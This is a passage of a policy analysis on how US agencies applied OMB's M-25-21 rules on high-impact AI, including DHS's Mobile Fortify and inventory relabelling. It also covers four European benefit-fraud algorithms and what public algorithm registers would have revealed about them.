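| Finding that a use on OMB's default list is not high-impact | The AI's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | A summary with the reason |

A pilot still has to follow the minimum practices "where practicable". Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from the practices altogether.

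Most of this was familiar to agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US campaign group, pointed out that the Biden administration had introduced similar safeguards in March 2024. Agencies therefore had about two years to prepare for the deadline.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on critical infrastructure, for example, or on someone's rights, health, safety or access to services. Vought also listed 15 groups of uses that count as high-impact by default, including face recognition by law enforcement, medical diagnosis, risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country, and the screening of job applicants.

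According to Brookings, the Biden administration's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The fraud model would probably have met that test even if an official read every flagged claim, because the model determines which claims the official reads with suspicion. Under the new test, the agency can argue that the official's own reading is the basis for the decision.

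That argument is weaker than it looks, because the memorandum refers to "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. It also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. But a footnote allows for AI that is part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result, and the default list covers only AI that is a principal basis. An official who denies that a tool is a principal basis can therefore remove it from both the default list and the high-impact category.

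Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, since most such systems inform a person who makes it. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer, but it would also cover a chatbot that tidies the wording of a case summary. OMB had reason to want a narrower category, because an agency that must assess hundreds of minor tools will have less time for the dangerous ones.

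ELITE, a tool that the data analysis company Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shows where the narrow test can go wrong. It uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that DHS judged it not high-impact because its output was limited to addresses in a standard format and was not a principal basis for any decision. An address does not determine whether ICE may arrest someone, but if officers rely on it to decide which home to visit, a mistake could send them to the wrong family.

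### How many uses lost the label

Agencies labelled 445 use cases high-impact in their 2025 inventories, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, they put 351, or 16.5%, in the two Biden-era categories. The share fell partly because NASA added 407 entries, mostly research. Without those entries, the 2025 share would have been about 14%, so they account for more than a third of the fall.

Agencies listed another 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact but that they judged were not. DHS had 46 of these among its active uses in January 2026, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. For most of the 46, it explained that the AI only supported a decision.

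Of the use cases Brookings could match across both years' inventories, 175 kept a high-risk label under the new rules and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded tools included machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Eight other uses gained the label, some of them in medical diagnosis and billing.

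Most of the riskier uses therefore stayed in the category, but the true number of downgrades is probably higher than 32 because Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries. The new wording is not the only cause, since the label brings extra work and agencies had a reason to avoid it under both administrations. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that DHS first put 33% of its uses in the Biden-era categories in 2024 and then downgraded several immigration tools.

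### What agencies did by April

More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. Agencies had begun posting those inventories in January, so the figure mainly shows how much work remained before the deadline. A missing answer can also mean that an agency had a safeguard but did not record it.

Around the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the main results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

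| Agency | What it did or said | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four out of deployment | Why it moved the four |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short | Which uses these were |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | It did not comment |
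| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Its other two high-impact uses had no appeal process listed |
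| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | Its inventory had no risk labels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | Whether they had complied |

Veterans Affairs had the most to do and made the most visible effort. Its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed tumour could be fatal. But a completed inventory field does not show how well the department tested a tool. Friedler also noticed that the department explained less about how it protected veterans in its 2025 inventory than in its 2024 one.

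The four uses that Veterans Affairs retired or returned to development may be the best evidence that the deadline led agencies to take AI out of service. Labor's statement is stronger, but outsiders cannot check it because the department had not published risk labels before. It now lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The State Department's retired pilot is weak evidence because a pilot could have been exempt, and a spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI.

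Relabelling was not always evasive. The Department of Energy's two relabelled uses were Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One was Microsoft's ordinary office assistant, which probably never belonged in the high-impact category. Explaining the change would have strengthened the department's case, and M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a reason when they decide that a use on the default list is not high-impact.

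FedScoop found only one waiver in use, also at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department had labelled the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Agencies had little reason to request waivers when they could change a tool's label or report a safeguard as "in progress" without visible consequence.

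A partial government shutdown had left DHS with reduced staff for more than 50 days. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, did not accept this as an excuse because everyone had known the deadline for a year. The shutdown may explain a late website update, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving safeguards unfinished on tools that officers kept using.

### Homeland Security's July inventory

In its July update, DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard information. It also changed the status or label of several uses, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes.

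| Use case | Before | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate capture and analysis (ICE) | In operation, safeguards "in progress" | Pilot, safeguard fields erased |
| Mobile identity checks for travellers (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact, safeguard fields filled in | Not high-impact, fields erased |
| Search of visa applicants' records (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | High-impact | Not high-impact |
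| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact, first deployed in 2019 | Retired |
| Résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact, first deployed in January 2026 | Retired |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool (Transportation Security Administration) | Lower category | High-impact, with safeguards described |
| AskTSA, an assistant for customer service staff (Transportation Security Administration) | In use since December 2024 | Entry deleted |

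The licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025. Now that it is listed as a pilot, it no longer needs the full set of safeguards, provided that ICE has limited its scale and duration. Cutting the tool back to a small trial would have given drivers some protection. However, DHS gave no reason for the change, and ICE may have changed only the label in the inventory, in which case drivers lost the prospect of a completed impact assessment.

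The change to the traveller identity tool is harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had already filled in the safeguard fields and could have left them in place after changing the label. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." DHS did explain its change to the visa records search, saying that the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Readers can at least dispute that explanation. The search tool uses face recognition to detect fraud, so a false match could plausibly count against an applicant.

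Hurricane Score rated immigrants living in the community while their cases were pending on a scale from one to five, with a higher number indicating a greater risk that the person would disappear. If the deadline led ICE to retire it, this would be the most important known result of M-25-21, because the tool had been in use for about seven years and concerned people's liberty. But DHS did not give that reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. A replacement, an expired contract or a change in detention policy could also explain the retirement.

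The deletion of the AskTSA entry matters less to the public, but it is a worse sign for the inventory because an inventory should keep a record of retired uses.

Some of the revisions made the inventory more accurate. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July entry gave its start date as June 2025. Bowman praised the new entry's detail on the supplier, risks and precautions, but objected that ICE had used the tool for a year before the inventory showed it was in use. The Transportation Security Administration moved Answer Engine into the high-impact category and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman thought travellers might need one, since a wrong result could stop someone from flying or lead to their detention.

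### Hiring tools in August

ICE's retired résumé screener used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants. ICE had labelled it high-impact, but agencies could often place similar tools outside that category under advice the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued on 27 August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM regarded most AI for four hiring tasks as not high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before a job offer and analysing hiring figures.

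OPM based this on its reading of "principal basis". It reasoned that an official's review justifies the decision if the official independently reviews the data behind an AI-assisted assessment, examines its logic and then adopts it. OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

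This reasonably describes a careful official with a handful of candidates. It fits less well when AI ranks 500 applicants and the official studies only the top 20. Nobody has independently reviewed the other 480, so the ranking is very likely a principal basis for rejecting them, even by OPM's standard. An agency that reads only the memo's general conclusion could easily miss this.

Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but worried about the advice on evaluating applicants, because summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets a job. The EU's AI Act is stricter, since it treats tools that score job applicants as high-risk. OPM reminded agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit a tool. A careful agency could still test a screening tool and offer appeals, but after August it has less reason to.

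### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. ICE and CBP both listed it as high-impact, and DHS did not use the "principal basis" argument for it, so the deadline applied in full.

An officer uses a phone to photograph a person's face, and can also capture fingerprints without contact or photograph an identity document. The app sends these to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported from an internal document that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

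The app first appeared in the inventory on 28 January 2026, eight months after ICE started using it. ICE's entry, which a searchable copy of the inventory reproduces as DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, named NEC, a Japanese technology company, as CBP's supplier and gave 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation. Every safeguard was still "in progress", including testing before deployment, the impact assessment, staff training, the fail-safe and the appeal process. ICE should have described the app's potential impacts, but instead wrote that the assessment would identify them.

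ICE also stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, and referred readers to CBP's entry. CBP runs the models, but ICE officers decide what to do about a possible match for someone they have stopped, so ICE needs to know how often the matches are wrong.

The January entry did not by itself show a breach of the memorandum, because the deadline was still two months away. M-25-21 also requires testing and an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, and ICE launched the app almost seven weeks after Vought signed the memorandum. But the text is unclear about whether tools launched during the year of preparation had to comply from their first day.

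After 3 April, ICE and CBP had to stop using Mobile Fortify or obtain a waiver if its safeguards were still unfinished. In April FedScoop still described the app as deployed, and DHS published nothing new until July. FedScoop's account of the July inventory does not list the app among the uses that DHS had retired, relabelled or returned to a pilot, so DHS probably kept its high-impact label and added at least some of the missing safeguard information. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the tools whose safeguards DHS had not previously documented. Answering that would require dated assessments, which the inventory does not contain.

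Meanwhile, Cox (2026) reported in June, in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, that ICE intended to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking people's immigration status. A separate assessment of this expansion would be useful because local police would use the results in different situations and with different training than ICE officers.

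### Congress and the courts

By the time Mobile Fortify entered the inventory, politicians and campaigners were already objecting to it. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that Democratic lawmakers wanted to limit its misuse. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists a letter about the app from senators to ICE. In November 2025, a coalition complained in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is the campaign group that had tried to list Washington's decision systems. Congress does not appear to have passed any restriction on the app since then.

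Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026, also before the entry appeared, over a months-long immigration operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes a section on what the plaintiffs call the "Biometric Scanning Policy". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, they argued that the operation violated the Constitution's division of power between the states and the federal government, exceeded what Congress had authorised, and broke the law on how agencies make decisions.

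Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November 2026 without deciding whether the face scans were lawful. Many of the agents had left Illinois by the time the state and city sued, so she found that the claims rested on speculation about future misconduct. *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that Ellis "does not condone" the administration's actions and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to try again. She advised them to focus on policies the government was actively enforcing when they filed.

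Other cases concern people who watched or recorded immigration officers. Observers in Maine sued in February 2026, alleging that officers had told them they were being added to a database of "domestic terrorists". In October, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that records from a Maine observer lawsuit show how information ICE holds on a person can reach border screening.

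EPIC and three individuals brought another case in California on 24 July. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that DHS has a secret policy of collecting and keeping information on peaceful observers, partly with face-scanning apps, and has punished some of them by cancelling their access to faster airport screening. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says that a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs rely on the Privacy Act, the law on agency decisions and the right to free speech, and ask the court to declare the policy illegal and stop it. A victory would restrict some of the surveillance whether or not DHS had completed every field in its inventory.

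The EPIC case also shows how easily a department can remove its own safeguards. A 2023 DHS directive prohibited using face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. According to EPIC, DHS withdrew the directive in February 2025 and took it off its website. Illinois and Chicago also referred to the loss of such safeguards in their lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

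### Who can enforce the memorandum

Agencies themselves are mostly responsible for enforcing M-25-21. Each chief AI officer keeps the list of high-impact uses, can overrule a colleague's decision that a tool is not high-impact, and can revoke a waiver. The same officer is also supposed to promote AI use throughout the agency. An officer who has spent a year persuading staff to adopt a tool may be reluctant to switch it off over an unfinished appeal process.

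Large agencies must also have an AI governance board that includes members from offices such as privacy and civil rights. One of the agency's top leaders chairs the board and the chief AI officer is vice-chair, so the board does not provide outside oversight either.

OMB can ask an agency for proof that it follows the minimum practices, and agencies must report waivers to it within 30 days. The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system. OMB has plenty of informal influence, but in the same memorandum it urges agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. There is no public sign that OMB has ordered an agency to stop using a system or reprimanded one for missing the deadline, though it may have done so privately.

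People affected by a system are unlikely to be able to enforce the memorandum directly. According to a footnote, it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. If an officer wrongly identified someone with Mobile Fortify, that person would need another legal basis to sue, as the plaintiffs in Illinois and California did. The inventory entry might still help as evidence, because in it ICE acknowledged using the app before completing its tests.

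GAO and the agencies' inspectors general can examine the documents behind the entries but can only recommend changes. They could check when an official signed each impact assessment and whether the agency was using the system without one after 3 April. For Mobile Fortify and the licence-plate tool, those dates would largely settle whether DHS broke the rule. No such audit has appeared yet.

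## How harmful government algorithms came to light

Campaigners were already objecting to Mobile Fortify two months before the app appeared in the US inventory. Similarly, the faults of four European fraud detection systems, three Dutch and one British, came to light through complaints, journalism, audits and information requests rather than register entries. In two of these cases no register existed yet, and in the other two the agency had not listed the system.

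### The childcare benefit model

Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to light. The tax authority's benefits office had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, and many of them ended up in serious difficulty. The office pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The affair helped to bring down the government, the Dutch IT news site Computable reported.

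The office used a machine-learning model as one way to choose which parents to investigate, and abandoned it after the scandal broke. Critics objected that the model used parents' income and whether they were Dutch. But Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, a technical account of a later investigation in Rotterdam, warns that it is still unclear how large a role the model played.

The data protection authority established the misuse of nationality data by investigating the office itself. The office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but the tax authority's systems still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for processing such data without a legal basis (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "unlawful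 processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

A register entry would have been more likely to help in this case than in the others. Many registers have a field for data sources, and the word "nationality" there would have alarmed any discrimination lawyer who read it. The entry would not have shown how officials treated the parents they suspected.

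The regulator later fined the tax authority over FSV, a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to a letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, €750,000 of that fine was for inaccurate data and €450,000 was for failing to get the data protection officer's advice during the impact assessment. A register's field for impact assessments would probably have shown only that an assessment existed.

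The investigations have continued. Ministerie van Financiën's *Belastingdienst* (2025) relayed the regulator's findings about a database called the Risk Analysis Model. The regulator's inquiry also covered six similar systems. A month later, the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to check whether its selection tools comply with privacy law, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025).

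### The student-finance checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, used a risk profile to find students who only claimed to have moved out. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examined the profile, it used three criteria, giving higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. Computable reports that DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of these scores.

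Reporters from NOS op 3 and Investico found the problem by asking lawyers about their cases. According to Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2023), a letter the minister sent to parliament the day the story appeared, 97% of the students whose cases reached court had a migration background. This was rough evidence, since students who go to court may differ from the others DUO checked. But DUO had no better evidence because it held no data on students' migration background, as the minister acknowledged in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten* (2023). By then he had told DUO to switch to random checks.

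The national register had been open for six months but contained no student-finance algorithms. Other safeguards had failed too. DUO had never carried out a data protection impact assessment for the profile, which dated from before such assessments became compulsory. A government review of polluted data had covered the algorithm, but DUO kept using it.

If DUO had written a register entry, it would probably have sounded harmless. In a study after the news broke, DUO called the profile simple and effective and said it made no direct distinction by migration background. A reader who knew which students tend to live near their parents might have suspected a problem, but proving it required figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Part of the fault also lay outside the profile, because staff chose students registered within two kilometres of their parents for home visits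 more often than the scores alone would suggest.

The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and apologised. The data protection authority went further and found direct discrimination, because the criteria had no objective justification. In *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), Amnesty International called for strict regulation of all such profiling. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse the financial measures it had imposed through these checks since 2012, according to Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026). It set aside €61 million for the people affected.

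### Rotterdam's welfare score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a risk score between 0 and 1 and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in its report *gekleurde technologie* that the model used low literacy as a proxy, which could lead to biased results. The office also found that the city had no algorithm register and so no full overview of the algorithms it was using.

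The city put the model on hold in mid-2021, after its own tests found bias that it could not remove. By March 2022 it had launched a register that included the model, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (2022). Residents could therefore look up the model only after the city had stopped using it.

Journalists later showed in detail what was wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It eventually handed over the trained model too. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the reporters found the data in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. Feathers (2023) noted in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts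 About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

With the model and the data, the reporters could test how each input affected the scores. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They ran similar tests on all 315 inputs, which included language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch were among those who scored higher. The reporters could not check whether the higher-scoring groups also broke the rules more often, because they had no results by group. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than random selection.

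In its current entry in the national register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the Municipality of Rotterdam says the algorithm did not process information such as nationality, age or health status. The 2020 version that Lighthouse Reports tested did use age. These accounts could both be accurate, because the city built a new model every year, but the entry does not specify a version. It names two databases and gives a few examples of their contents, including a job seeker's "skills and qualities", which could cover both language skills and a caseworker's impressions. The impact assessment field is empty. The city does explain that it stopped work on an improved model because it could not rule out bias.

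Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the bias before the model went into use by studying its categories. The audit office's warning about literacy supports this argument. They also credit the journalists with ending the model in 2023, but this is less convincing because the municipality of Rotterdam told councillors that it had last used the algorithm in 2021 and that by June 2023 it had paused the development of a successor.

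### The British advances model

People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. A model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores each request for fraud risk, and staff review the high-risk ones before deciding whether to pay.

The DWP had refused to give details of its algorithms despite many information requests. In July 2022 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, confirmed that the department was using machine learning on Universal Credit advances, according to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* by the legal charity Public Law Project. The charity later obtained an internal DWP analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically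 significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP had concluded that there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also pressed the DWP to publish its tests for bias. The DWP promised to, but its July 2024 annual report did not include them, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The results appeared a year later in the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which compared how often the model flagged each group and how often staff then rejected the flagged requests.

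| Applicants | Did the model flag them more often? | Were the flags right more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Some other age groups | Yes | No, less often |
| Couples, and people who reported an illness | Yes | Yes |
| Non-UK nationals | Yes | About equally often |

The clearest problem is that the model flagged some age groups more often, with fewer of those flags correct. The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Suppose the model flagged 10% of UK nationals and 20% of others, and staff rejected 30% of the flagged requests in both groups. A flag would then be equally reliable for both groups, but 14% of non-UK nationals would go through a needless check, compared with 7% of UK nationals. The model would be fair by the first measure and unfair by the second. The DWP could not test for bias by race or sex because too few of the flagged claimants had answered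 its equality questions.

The department kept the model and promised to retrain it. On 16 December 2025, more than three years after the auditors confirmed that the model existed, it published a register entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The entry has some useful details, such as that staff who review a request don't know whether the model flagged it or it belongs to a random control group. But the department withheld 17 fields, including most of those on training data. Under both impact assessments and risks, it wrote that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", and readers have to follow a link to learn about the disparities.

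The DWP also withheld the scale of use, which readers need to judge the model. The model assesses about a million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. Without the total number of flagged requests, outsiders cannot work out how many people the model flagged wrongly.

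Some checks have taken place in private. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that the DWP had shown it classified information and that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The disparity by nationality could still arise, because other inputs can vary with nationality. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no rates and replied that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review.

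### The evidence compared with register fields

| System | What exposed the fault | Closest register field | What an entry would have had to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit | Parents' cases, then the regulator's inspection of the office's data | Data sources | The office used nationality without a legal basis |
| Student finance | Lawyers' case files, then national statistics on origin | None | Students with a migration background faced far more checks |
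| Rotterdam | An audit, then the model, its code and its training data | Data sources | Poor Dutch and caseworkers' impressions could raise a person's score |
| British advances | Rates of flags and rejections by group | Performance, impact assessments | For some age groups, the model flagged more people and was right less often |

Registers mostly describe how a system is built and what it is for, but much of this evidence concerned what happened to people, which neither the registers in Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's survey nor the planned EU database covers. If the agencies had truthfully answered the US form's question about demographic variables, they would have listed nationality for the childcare model and age for the Rotterdam and DUO systems, but not migration background for DUO.

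Publishing a full list of variables would be an easy improvement, although agencies would object that fraudsters could exploit it. Results by group would be more valuable but harder to produce. DUO did not have the data to calculate them, and the DWP had too few answers. A statistics office can sometimes supply the missing data by linking records, as happened with DUO. Few readers could use the model itself, so agencies would do better to give it to an auditor than to publish it.

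### What registers might still have done

Registers cannot fairly be blamed for all four cases. The childcare model and Rotterdam's score were out of use before there was a register to list them. DUO's profile overlapped with the national register for only six months, and registration was voluntary. The British model is a fairer test, because central departments had to publish records from February 2024 and the DWP took another 22 months to publish one for this model. An earlier entry would have spared campaigners from having to establish that the model existed.

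A duty to publish may also deter officials from launching a system they could not defend in public. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it, and the Dutch evidence is discouraging. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for Bits of Freedom, describes how Breda used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, knowing it had no legal basis. Breda had nothing in the register, so a voluntary scheme put little pressure on it. But Amsterdam, which had the most entries of the ten cities studied, also worked on a poverty project while officials admitted in their minutes that they were still looking for a legal basis.

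These four systems became public because somebody exposed them, so they are not evidence of how often registers prevent harm. All four were used to detect fraud in benefits or grants, and they come from two countries with active journalists and campaigners. A better test would audit a random sample of listed and unlisted systems and compare what share of each had serious faults.

Journalists and lawyers can also use register entries to work out what to ask for, as Bagchi did in her study. She read the ten cities' register entries and press reports, then requested impact assessments and bias analyses for their fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms. She could then compare the replies with the register. Tilburg had 13 entries but no data protection impact assessment for any of them, though the law may not have required one because none of the 13 was a profiling or fraud-detection tool.

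She requested documents on a type of algorithm rather than on particular register entries, partly to find unlisted systems. She received documents on 11 algorithms from four cities. Nijmegen, which had no entries, was the only city to send its documents within the legal deadline. The Hague had 37 entries and had sent nothing after more than six months.
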